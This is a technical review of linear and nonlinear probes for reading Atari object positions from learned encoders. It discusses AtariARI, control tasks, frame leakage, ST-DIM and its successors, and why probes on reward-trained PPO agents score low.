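A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did little to raise their selectivity.

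Selectivity can also show an effect of training when accuracy is almost the same as the untrained baseline's. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the trained layer encoded something closer to grammar.

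Control tasks are hard to carry over to Atari because frames have no obvious counterpart to a word. Belinkov notes that these tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them more widely. Giving each screen column a random new number only renames the classes for a softmax classifier. The classifier would do exactly as well on the control task as on the real one, so its selectivity would be 0 however good the encoder was. The control is easy because any relabelling of the columns is a function of the column, which the representation contains.

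*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection for language. Its probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task, but choosing labels at random doesn't guarantee this. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it as meaning that one can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features.

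A better control for games accounts for time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where success was more common at earlier positions. One control gave every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Atari episodes often begin alike, so the time since the start can predict where objects are. A researcher could shuffle the ball's heights among frames taken at the same time in different episodes. The probe's score on the shuffled labels would then reflect only what time predicts, and the drop from its real score would show how well it distinguishes frames taken at the same time.

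### How powerful should a probe be?

Selectivity didn't end the dispute over whether to use linear or complex probes, and Hewitt and Liang's own results give some support to each side. On a harder task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%, so the simpler probe probably couldn't capture some of the structure. But the probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

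Several proposals in Belinkov's review make the probe's complexity part of the result. Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, which penalises a probe that needs more complexity or more data to reach its accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes also need more training data.

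For object positions, it seems more useful to train probes of varying complexity, since the gap between a simple probe and a complex one is informative. In Singh's experiment, ridge regression reached an R² of 0.9977 and a two-layer network reached 0.9994. The unexplained share of the variance fell from 0.0023 to 0.0006, which roughly halves the typical error. A linear map could therefore recover the position almost entirely, and a little precision was encoded nonlinearly. If ridge regression had scored 0.3 and the network 0.99, the position would be in the representation but not in a form that a linear action layer could use.

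### Leakage between neighbouring frames

Test frames should be new to the probe, but splitting frames at random doesn't ensure this, because successive labelled frames are a fifteenth of a second apart and nearly identical. If a researcher pooled all 50,000 frames of AtariARI's protocol and drew 35,000 at random for training, each immediate neighbour of a test frame would have a 70% chance of being in the training set, and 91% of test frames would have at least one neighbour there. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help, because frames that differ by even one pixel don't count as duplicates.

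A probe could then do well by memorising roughly where the ball was at each point in an episode, because the score, the clock and the remaining bricks together identify the time to within a few seconds. How much memorising helps depends on the metric. If the ball moves 8 pixels between labelled frames, predicting its position from a neighbouring frame gives an exact-match accuracy of 0 but an R² of 0.97. For an object that moves slowly or pauses, memorising can raise both metrics.

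Splitting the data by episode reduces the overlap between training and test frames, because all the frames of one game go into the same set. AtariARI's software returns separate lists of episodes for training, validation and testing, which suggests that Anand and colleagues split their data this way. Some overlap can remain because the games are deterministic, so two episodes can open with nearly the same frames.

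Shuffling labels frame by frame can't detect leakage, because neighbouring frames no longer have similar labels. A better check is to swap whole sequences of labels, pairing the frames of one episode with the ball positions of another. The labels still change smoothly from frame to frame but are unrelated to the picture. If a probe trained on them predicts well on test frames, it is identifying moments in the game rather than the ball's position, either because the split leaks or because the episodes resemble one another.

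Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a test set contains less independent evidence than its frame count suggests. AtariARI's 10,000 test frames cover about 11 minutes of play, perhaps only a handful of games of Pong. To estimate the uncertainty of a score, a researcher should resample whole episodes, because resampling single frames treats near-copies as independent. Small differences between published scores also deserve caution, because they may come from differences in the probing procedure or the frames used. Singh's training logs gave R² values between 0.9305 and 0.9974 for a set of encoders, but when he probed them all again with one procedure on identical frames, their scores differed by only 0.0006.

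## Which encoders trained without reward make object positions readable?

Anand and colleagues released AtariARI together with Spatiotemporal DeepInfoMax (ST-DIM), their method for training encoders. ST-DIM trains an encoder on frames of play, without rewards or labels, to recognise which frame comes next. In their 2019 comparison, linear probes read object positions better, on average, from ST-DIM encoders than from the other encoders trained without labels.

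### How ST-DIM trains an encoder

ST-DIM works on 64 pairs of consecutive frames at a time, drawn at random from several episodes. Given the first frame of a pair, the network has to pick out its true successor from all 64 second frames. Methods that learn by telling true pairs from false ones are called *contrastive*. For a frame x_t, the loss, known as InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [ exp f(x_t, x_{t+1}) / Σ exp f(x_t, x*) ]

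where x_{t+1} is the true next frame and the sum runs over all 64 candidates x*, including the true one. The function f scores how well two frames match:

f(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here φ(x) is the encoder's vector for frame x, and W is a matrix trained along with the encoder. Guessing gives a loss of log 64, or 4.16, and picking the right frame with complete confidence gives 0.

This scoring rule closely resembles AtariARI's probe. Each candidate frame acts as a class with its own weight vector, Wφ(x*), and a softmax over the weighted sums gives the probabilities. Any information the task uses from φ(x_t) must therefore be linearly readable, as Anand and colleagues intended. The resemblance may also give contrastive encoders an advantage on this benchmark, because a softmax classifier cannot easily recover a position that an encoder stores as a single number.

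Lowering the InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on the *mutual information* between consecutive frames, or how much one frame reveals about the other. The bound is log 64 minus the loss, so it can't exceed log 64, or six bits. Specifying just the horizontal position of a ball that is equally likely to be in any of 160 columns takes 7.3 bits. One comparison of whole frames therefore does little to make the encoder record everything on the screen.

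ST-DIM gets around this limit by making many smaller comparisons. A middle layer of the encoder produces a grid of local vectors φ_{m,n}, and each of them depends on a patch about one sixteenth the size of the frame. Two scores take the place of f in the loss:

global-local: g_{m,n} = φ(x_t)ᵀ W_g φ_{m,n}(x_{t+1})

local-local: f_{m,n} = φ_{m,n}(x_t)ᵀ W_l φ_{m,n}(x_{t+1})

ST-DIM sums two losses over all grid positions. The global-local term matches the vector for a whole frame with each patch of the next frame. The local-local term matches a patch with the patch at the same position in the next frame. The probes later use only the whole-frame vector φ(x_t), which the global-local term trains directly, while the local-local term improves the layers below that vector.

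### Do the patches help with small objects?

A ball of 8 pixels covers 0.02% of a full-size frame. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a frame into a short vector and reconstructs the picture from it, can therefore leave the ball out with almost no increase in error. So can a network that predicts the pixels of the next frame. But in an otherwise empty patch, only the ball distinguishes the true next patch from the 63 others, so ST-DIM has to encode the ball to match that patch.

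The 2019 results fit this reasoning. The table gives mean F1 scores on frames from random play. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an earlier method, also uses InfoNCE but matches whole frames with later ones.

| Category | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Agent position | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Other positions | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
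| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mean over the 22 games | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

For small objects, ST-DIM scored well below the 0.66 of a network trained on the labels. The VAE's mean score was below even the 0.44 of an untrained network. ST-DIM had the best or joint-best score of the four methods in 18 of the 22 games, all but Berzerk, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid. In River Raid, where the landscape scrolls past, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.34 for the untrained network.

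To find out what the patches contribute, Anand and colleagues trained Global-T-DIM, a version of ST-DIM that compares only whole frames. Its mean F1 was 0.55, and its score for small objects was 0.37, which is 0.14 below ST-DIM's. The patches helped just as much with larger objects, raising the score for the agent's position by 0.15 and for other positions by 0.16. The experiment removed both patch terms together, so it can't show which one matters more.

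In one variant, replacing InfoNCE with a different contrastive loss lowered the mean to 0.58. In another, taking the false candidates from a different game lowered it to 0.26, far below the untrained network's. A network can distinguish Pong from Breakout without locating the ball in either, so this task hardly trains the encoder to represent positions.

### The clock in Boxing

Boxing shows the same problem inside a single game. The screen displays two boxers from above, their scores, and a clock that counts down the round. These are the F1 scores for five of the game's seven labels:

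| Label | Pixel prediction | CPC | Global-T-DIM | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Opponent's x | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Opponent's y | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Player's x | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Player's y | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

In Boxing, CPC's encoder represents the clock well and the boxers hardly at all. Anand and colleagues explain that the clock is almost enough to solve the training task, because consecutive frames show nearly the same time and other frames usually don't. A round lasts two minutes, so the clock has about 120 readings. A network that used only the clock to pick the correct frame out of 64 would be right roughly 78% of the time, against 1.6% for guessing, and the two scores on the screen would settle many of the remaining ties. Learning where the boxers are then lowers the loss very little.

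Most patches don't include the clock, so ST-DIM can't use the displayed time to match them. Its encoder has to represent the boxers as well, and it still represents the clock.

Pixel prediction has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The boxers are large, so drawing them in the wrong place makes many pixels wrong, while a wrong digit on the clock affects only a few. Its score averaged over the boxers' four coordinates is 0.47, and ST-DIM's is 0.46. The two methods are therefore about equally good at locating the boxers, and ST-DIM's lead in Boxing comes entirely from the clock and the scores. Anand and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of training because their strengths are complementary.

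### Does it matter who played the game?

Random play produces a narrow range of frames. In Breakout, for example, a random player soon misses the ball, so most of the wall stays intact. Anand and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on frames from PPO agents trained for reward, and ST-DIM's mean score fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Its score fell in 14 games, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. The largest drops were in Q*bert (from 0.73 to 0.48), Ms. Pac-Man (from 0.72 to 0.49) and Breakout.

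| Method | Breakout, random player | Breakout, trained player | Small objects, random player | Small objects, trained player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VAE | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| CPC | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ST-DIM | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

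This is partly because the labels are harder to predict. The trained Breakout agent averaged 580 points, and a complete wall is worth 432, so its frames include every stage from a full wall to an empty one. More bricks vary enough to pass the entropy filter, and the ball reaches parts of the screen it rarely reaches under random play. But harder labels should also hurt the network trained on them, and its score fell by only 0.07 on Breakout and barely changed for small objects across all games. ST-DIM's Breakout score fell by 0.22.

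A shortcut like the Boxing clock could explain some of the rest. When a good player has knocked different holes in the wall, the bricks and the score identify a frame, so a contrastive encoder can leave out the ball more often. The small-object scores give this some support, since both contrastive methods lost about 0.10 and pixel prediction lost only 0.04. In Breakout itself, though, pixel prediction lost as much as ST-DIM, even though it has no false candidates to rule out. The loss there may have a more general cause, since the encoder has to describe a more varied screen in the same 256 numbers, without labels to indicate which details the probes will test.

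The published figures are inconclusive because they combine the results for Breakout's ball and bricks, and because the same player seems to have supplied the frames for training both the encoder and the probes. A cleaner experiment would train one encoder on each player's frames and probe both encoders on both sets of frames.

### Later methods on the same labels

#### A network that has learned how the memory changes

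Recording many players of different ability is one way to get more varied frames. In *Reasoning-Modulated Representations*, Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) recorded Agent57, a reward-trained agent with 32 policies, to imitate human players of varying skill in 24 games.

They first trained a network, the processor, to predict the console's memory one step later from all 1,024 bits of its current memory and the player's action. Then they froze the processor and attached it to a new encoder that received only pixels. They trained the encoder to produce vectors from which the frozen processor could predict the vectors for the next frame. During this training, the encoder never received a frame paired with the corresponding memory state.

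The comparison network was identical except that its processor learned from scratch, which amounts to an existing method called C-SWM. The pre-trained processor gave significantly better probe scores in 15 games and significantly worse ones only in Pitfall. Most gains were small, such as from 0.750 to 0.762 in Pong, and the largest was 0.05 in H.E.R.O.

When Veličković and colleagues used processors trained on other games, the encoder still did better than C-SWM in 64.6% of all pairings of games and worse in only 1.7%. This suggests that the gains don't depend entirely on what the processor learned about the particular game. The processor may supply something general about how objects and counters change, or it may help simply because it is frozen and limits what the encoder can learn.

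Their F1 scores aren't comparable with AtariARI's, because each probe predicts one bit of memory instead of the value of a whole byte. The highest bit of a coordinate may be easy to read because it only shows which side of the screen an object is on. The lowest bit changes with every pixel the object moves, so a linear classifier could hardly predict it even if the encoder stored the exact coordinate as a single number.

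#### Frames with parts hidden

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) covered 40% of each frame with random noise before probing. Across 20 games, this lowered the mean F1 of an ST-DIM encoder trained on complete frames from 0.70 to 0.34.

Their remedy, masked ST-DIM, hides part of the picture during training too. It covers 40% of the first frame in each pair, so the encoder has to match a partly covered frame with a complete one. This raised the mean score to 0.64 and the score for small objects from 0.21 to 0.47. The amount hidden in training didn't have to match the amount hidden in the test. Encoders trained with 20% or 60% of the frame covered had mean scores of 0.59 and 0.61, and even with 80% covered the mean was 0.50.

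Meng and colleagues suggest that noise makes the positions of small objects harder to read because it can cover the objects completely. But if the noise hides each pixel independently, it completely covers an 8-pixel ball in fewer than one frame in a thousand. It seems more likely that an encoder trained on clean pictures works poorly on noisy ones.

The paper also reports that masked ST-DIM beat a network trained on the labels, which scored only 0.33. This result is questionable because the label-trained network scored within 0.01 of ordinary ST-DIM in all 20 games, although the two were trained in completely different ways. The paper attributes the similarity to both networks lacking a good starting point, but a fault in the set-up could also produce such close agreement.

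#### Wider encoders

The same team tried to improve ST-DIM on complete frames by giving the encoder a longer output vector, but lengthening the vector alone didn't help. In *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023), ST-DIM with 16,384 output units averaged 0.70 over 19 games, slightly less than the 0.72 it averaged with the original 256.

Their own method, DIM-UA, divides the 16,384 units among four output heads. Each head is meant to act as one map in an atlas, the mathematical term for a collection of maps that together cover a curved surface. During training, the global-local term uses the average of the four heads' outputs. Another part of the network estimates how well each head suits the current frame, and an extra loss term pushes these estimates away from being equal. After training, the encoder outputs only the vector from the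 head with the highest estimate.

DIM-UA averaged 0.75 and did at least as well as both versions of ST-DIM in every game. It scored 0.85 in Pong, where the original ST-DIM scored 0.81, and 0.64 in Boxing, where the original scored 0.58. About half of its 0.05 lead over the wide version of ST-DIM comes from Freeway, where the wide version averaged 0.30 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.355, so some runs must have failed almost completely. Without Freeway, DIM-UA averages 0.75 and the wide version 0.72.

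The benefit also depends on the number of output units. ST-DIM did better than DIM-UA with few units, and the two were about level at 2,048. Meng and colleagues attribute this to DIM-UA's multiple heads needing more training.

DIM-UA's score of 0.75 isn't directly comparable with the 0.68 that Anand and colleagues reported for ST-DIM, because the newer study left out Berzerk, River Raid and Yars' Revenge, three games with low scores. On the 19 remaining games, the network trained on the labels averages 0.84, and DIM-UA closes a little over a quarter of the gap between ST-DIM and that network.

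#### Does each object get its own place?

A probe on the whole vector can succeed even if object positions are mixed together across its features. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) tried to separate them by dividing the representation into slots, one per object. It used AtariARI's coordinate labels in 20 games to score how concentrated each object's position was in a few slots, with higher scores meaning more concentration. Its contrastive encoder scored only 0.014, compared with 0.007 for an untrained network. C-SWM scored 0.304, slightly more than the 0.266 of a network trained on the labels. On a second measure, whether each slot represented a single object, C-SWM scored only 0.041, compared with 0.198 for the network trained on the labels.

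*Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019) needed no probe because its encoder, Transporter, directly outputs points on the screen. The researchers compared the paths of these points with the true paths of objects for up to 200 frames, or about 13 seconds of play. Transporter followed the main objects more reliably than two earlier keypoint methods, except over short stretches of Ms. Pac-Man. A policy built on Transporter would receive positions as coordinates, which a linear layer can use.

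### Where do scores stand in 2026?

DIM-UA's 0.75 is the highest of these AtariARI means for an encoder trained without labels, but it is hard to compare with the newest encoders because recent studies often use other measures or environments. ST-DIM remains in use, for example as a baseline encoder for game-playing agents in *APF+* (2025). *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists linear probes with mean F1 scores among the standard ways to judge a representation, but *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) used AtariARI's labels for Breakout and Pong with regression probes and R².

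Some newer encoders learn by predicting the next frame's vector instead of its pixels. *LeWorldModel* (2026) probed one of these in simulated tasks outside Atari, such as pushing a block. In a task with cubes, this encoder and two other methods all represented a cube's orientation poorly, which AtariARI's position labels don't test.

General-purpose image encoders are another option, since they need no training on the game. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested DINOv3, an encoder that learned from images without labels, on 10,000 frames from each of two artificial worlds. Ridge regression recovered object positions with an average R² of 0.88. An untrained copy of the network reached 0.66 after the researchers tuned the penalty on the probe's weights, though it had seemed far worse before. Training the encoder made the most difference for the positions of animals.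 Even an R² of 0.88 would be too imprecise for a game like Pong, since it means a typical error of about 16 pixels for an object equally likely to be anywhere on the screen.

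## What do probes find in agents trained by reward?

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Anand and colleagues ran the AtariARI probes on agents that had learned to play for points. Over the 22 games, these probes had a mean F1 of 0.27, better than always guessing the most common label (0.11) but worse than probes on an untrained network (0.38).

The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how much one update can change the action probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) explains that PPO learns the policy directly, unlike value-based methods such as DQN.

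Each agent had the same encoder as the other methods in the paper, and the probes took as input the same 256 features that the agent's policy and value layers used. The paper describes the training length as both 50 million frames and 50 million timesteps, which differ by a factor of four if a timestep is one action held for four frames. The frames for every probe in the comparison came from the PPO agents, so the probes on the untrained network had the same labels.

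### How do the scores compare with the agents' play?

| Game | Agent's average points | Majority guess | Untrained network | PPO agent | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
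| Private Eye | −10.0 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Mean over the 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The Pong agent wins 21 to 0, the best possible result, yet probes on its features score 0.09. That figure covers all of Pong's variables, including the score display, so the probes for the ball could have scored somewhat higher. If a game's probe score is the mean of its category means, as the Boxing results imply, the probes for the ball's two coordinates averaged at most about 0.38, even if those for every other variable scored 0.

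The trained agent had a higher probe score than the untrained network only in Tennis. It loses that game by 4.3 points on average, but its probe score of 0.66 is higher than that of the encoder trained on the labels. The appendix has no error bars and no scores for single variables, so it is hard to say why Tennis stands out. The agent and the untrained network tied in Asteroids, and the agent scored lower in the other 20 games.

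More than half of the total gap comes from four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Pitfall and Venture. The agents averaged −10 points in Private Eye and 0 in the other three, so their encoders can have learned very little from rewards. Without these games, the gap is much smaller, but the untrained network still has a higher mean (0.35) than the agents (0.29).

Training seems to have made the features much worse for probing in Montezuma's Revenge, where probes scored 0.68 on the untrained network and 0.07 on the trained agent. A probe would score about the same as the majority guess if the encoder turned every frame into nearly the same vector. This could happen in a game where the agent never earns a point, because the correct value is then 0 whatever is on the screen, and the value layer can output 0 without features that vary.

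Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need thorough investigation with other policies and models. They also cite two earlier papers which argued that model-free agents, which learn without a model of how the game works, have trouble encoding high-level information about the game. There are other possible explanations for how an agent can win at Pong with a probe score of 0.09.

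### Did training discard the positions?

Reward does not train an encoder to preserve an object's position if that position affects neither the choice of action nor the value estimate. An untrained network mixes the whole screen into its features, so it retains some information about every object. Training could therefore improve an agent's play while lowering its average probe score.

A winning policy may need very little information. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so only the later layers learned. The first of those later layers had 64 units, and in one Pong agent only three of them were active. With sticky actions, which rule out a memorised sequence of moves, this agent beat its opponent by an average of 15.2 points. The average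 margin was still 14.8 points when Norton switched off the other 61 units, but the agent lost 21 to 0 when he switched off the three active ones instead.

Everything this policy used from the screen therefore passed through three numbers. Pong has four coordinates (two for the ball and one for each paddle), but a linear probe can recover at most three linearly independent quantities exactly from three numbers. At least one coordinate must therefore be partly unreadable to a linear probe at that layer, even though the agent wins. Norton ran no position probes, so we don't know which.

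Ordinary agents aren't nearly so sparse. When the convolutional layers could learn too, Norton's Pong agents used 58 to 64 of the 64 units. To check whether these units were redundant, Norton computed the *participation ratio* of the next layer's activity,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the activity. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n. It was 11.4 and 12.6 for the two trainable agents that averaged over 20 points, which leaves enough room for all of Pong's positions and velocities. The three-unit agent shows that a policy can discard positions and win, but not that ordinary training makes it do so.

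Freeway is a useful check because an agent can earn points without using the screen image. The player guides a chicken across a road, and always moving up earns about 65% of the best score. One of Norton's agents averaged 21.1 points with no active hidden units. Anand and colleagues' agent averaged 33.5, about as much as Norton's best agents, so it presumably reacted to the traffic. Yet its probe score was 0.10 below the untrained network's.

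*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) also gives some evidence about which differences PPO tends to suppress. Halvagal, Lee and Chung trained two networks with the same hidden layers to navigate a maze, one with DQN and one with PPO, and measured how similar each network's vectors were for different places in the maze. The DQN network had similar vectors for places that were equivalent by the maze's symmetry, while the PPO network had similar vectors for places that called for the same move.

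DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, Deep SARSA(n), which collects data as PPO does but learns values as DQN does. Its network showed the same pattern as DQN's, which suggests the difference comes from what the algorithm learns to predict. They made the same comparison in Pong, using frames mirrored top to bottom in place of exact symmetries, and report that the difference is consistent across domains.

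If PPO trains the encoder to give similar vectors to all the frames in which "up" is the right move, the ball's heights within that group become harder to tell apart. But a linear probe can pick out a small difference between vectors if it is consistent, so high similarity doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the ball's height.

Training the value estimate also pushes a PPO encoder to keep object positions, though perhaps only weakly. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that the policy's training signal dominated the value signal in their shared encoder. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave the policy and the value estimate separate encoders. Successive vectors then shared less information in the policy's encoder, and more in the value encoder, than they had in a shared encoder. A ball's position at one step largely predicts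 its position at the next, so the policy's encoder may have kept less information about the ball. Dropping the clock or the scenery would have the same effect.

### Are the positions there in a nonlinear form?

Training a nonlinear probe on the same features would test this directly, but Anand and colleagues report only linear probes. Other networks can represent the position of Pong's ball almost linearly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate the game. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND, and small neural networks raised this only to 0.995 and 0.99. Both models did worse in Breakout, with an R² of at most 0.85, and some of DIAMOND's decoder layers encoded the ball nonlinearly. These results may not carry over to agents trained by reward, because a policy only has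 to choose a move, while a simulator has to draw the ball in the right place.

PPO's policy layer is linear, but its input features can be nonlinear functions of the ball's position, such as a feature that is 1 only when the ball is above the paddle. Even a nonlinear probe would predict the ball's exact row poorly if the features don't differ from one row to the next.

The strict 256-way scoring may also partly explain the low scores, and ridge regression on the same features would show how much. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because ST-DIM's encoder scored 0.79 on frames from the same Pong agent.

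### Did the probes read the wrong layer?

An agent's convolutional layers preserve the layout of the screen, because each unit responds to one region. Which units are active therefore indicates the ball's position, and a probe may be able to read it there even if it is gone by the last layer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such a layout in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its probes predicted facts about individual squares from the activations for a single square or a three-by-three block.

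Probe results for Norton's three-unit agent would depend heavily on the layer probed. Its random convolutional layers output 3,136 features, and a probe on these could recover many things that are missing from the three active units in the next layer, possibly including the ball's height.

In a model that simulates the game, the choice of layer to probe may hardly matter. Probing IRIS for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout gave an R² of 0.84 at the first transformer layer and 0.85 at the last. But IRIS has to predict the screen, so it needs the ball's position throughout, while a policy can replace the position with something more useful for choosing a move.

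For AtariARI's agents, the last layer is still the right one to probe if we want to know what information is available to the policy layer. The choice of layer alone also can't explain why the agents did worse than the untrained network, because that network was probed at the same layer. Training must have changed what the layer contains, and scores from earlier layers would show where the change happened.

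### Could the policy store relations instead of coordinates?

To return the ball in Pong, an agent needs to know whether the ball is above or below its paddle, and it can know this without knowing the height of either. The following example is invented, but it shows how badly a probe can do in such a case. Let b be the ball's height and p the paddle's, both measured from the bottom of the screen, and suppose the policy uses only

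d = b − p

The agent moves up if d is positive and down if it is negative. It plays well, so the paddle stays near the ball, and its height is p = b + e, where e is an error that averages 0 and is independent of the ball's height. Substituting this into the formula for d gives

d = b − (b + e) = −e

The ball's height has cancelled out. Four frames are enough to see the effect:

| Ball (b) | Error (e) | Paddle (p) | d | Action |
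|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +4 | 54 | −4 | down |
| 50 | −4 | 46 | +4 | up |
| 150 | +4 | 154 | −4 | down |
| 150 | −4 | 146 | +4 | up |

A probe that reads d = 4 can't distinguish a ball at 50 from one at 150. Its best prediction is always the mean, 100, so its R² is 0. A more powerful probe wouldn't help, because d is independent of b. But every action depends on the ball's position. If we raise the ball in the first row from 50 to 60 without moving the paddle, d goes from −4 to 6, and the agent moves up instead of down.

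A real paddle doesn't follow the ball this neatly. We can allow for a paddle that lags by measuring heights from the middle of the screen and setting p = αb + e, where α is the fraction of the ball's distance from the middle that the paddle covers on average. Then d = (1 − α)b − e, and the best linear probe has

R² = (1 − α)² Var(b) / [(1 − α)² Var(b) + Var(e)]

Suppose the ball's height has a standard deviation of 46 pixels and the error has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. With α = 1, R² is 0, as before, but with α = 0.9 it rises to 0.46. If the paddle instead moves independently of the ball, with the same standard deviation, R² is 0.5, and if the paddle stands still, R² is 1. The encoder is the same in all these cases, so the scores differ only because the paddle moves differently. Probing an agent on frames from its own games, as Anand and colleagues did, could therefore give lower scores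 to agents that follow the ball better.

A researcher can easily test this explanation by training a probe to predict the ball's RAM label minus the paddle's. If that probe succeeds while a probe for the ball's height fails, the encoder represents the ball's position relative to the paddle but not the height itself. Another test is to collect frames in which the paddle moves at random and check whether the ball's height becomes easier to decode. The published scores can't confirm or rule out this explanation because each AtariARI label describes a single variable.

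Relations might also explain the low score in Boxing, where what matters is presumably the boxers' positions relative to each other. They can't explain the low score in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent earned no reward there and so couldn't learn which relations were useful.

Even a network that receives the exact coordinates might not keep them. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes PPO agents for a custom version of Pong whose input was just six numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity. Agents with a hidden size of only 16 reached a perfect average score of 21, though Pong agents can also come to rely on the opponent's paddle. A probe on the input would recover all six numbers perfectly, because they are the input. The hidden units only have to compute what the next move requires, so a probe on them could fail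 to recover some of the six.

### Have later studies confirmed the low scores?

No published study appears to have repeated the appendix's test across many Atari games with reward-trained agents, whether PPO, DQN or Rainbow (an extension of DQN). The low scores therefore still come from one set of 2019 PPO agents, although there is related evidence from other kinds of agents.

The closest parallel is a study of MuZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained MuZero jointly with a decoder that redraws the screen from the agent's hidden state. The Breakout agent averaged 359 points, but the ball was missing from the decoder's pictures. In Pong, where the agent averaged 19.65, the ball was visible but blurry. Agents without a decoder averaged 383 in Breakout and 20.07 in Pong, so adding one had little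 effect on play.

An agent is unlikely to score 359 points in Breakout without any information about the ball. The ball is more likely missing because the decoder, like a VAE, can leave out a few pixels with almost no increase in error. Guei and colleagues gave the decoder's error 25 times its normal weight in the Atari games, but the ball still contributes just as little to that error relative to the rest of the screen. A position probe on MuZero's hidden state would be a better test, because the probe's loss depends only on the position.

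For transformer agents, the evidence is about attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) reports that, in one model trained on 41 games, some attention heads consistently focused on the parts of the screen that contained the player's character and other objects. The model evidently takes in information from those places, but it could use that information to choose a move without storing the objects' positions in a form that a linear probe could read.

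## Does a higher probe score go with better play?

The AtariARI benchmark is based on the assumption that an encoder whose vectors contain a game's state variables will help with later tasks, such as learning to play. Anand and colleagues didn't test this by training agents on their encoders. Their results for reward-trained agents also give little reason to assume it, since the agent that won every point at Pong had a far lower probe score than the one that lost at Tennis.

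Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Anand and colleagues' paper raised this issue. One wrote that it "remains an open question" which decodable variables are really important. The other asked whether the benchmark's score translates into performance on downstream tasks, and warned that representations that look meaningful to people don't always lead to good play.

A direct test is to probe many encoders, train the same kind of agent on top of each, and compare the ranking by probe score with the ranking by agent performance. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, but mostly with probes for things other than state variables. They object that state-variable probes need handcrafted labels for every environment, and that earlier work had not shown that scores on these probes go with performance.

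### Probing for reward and for an expert's actions

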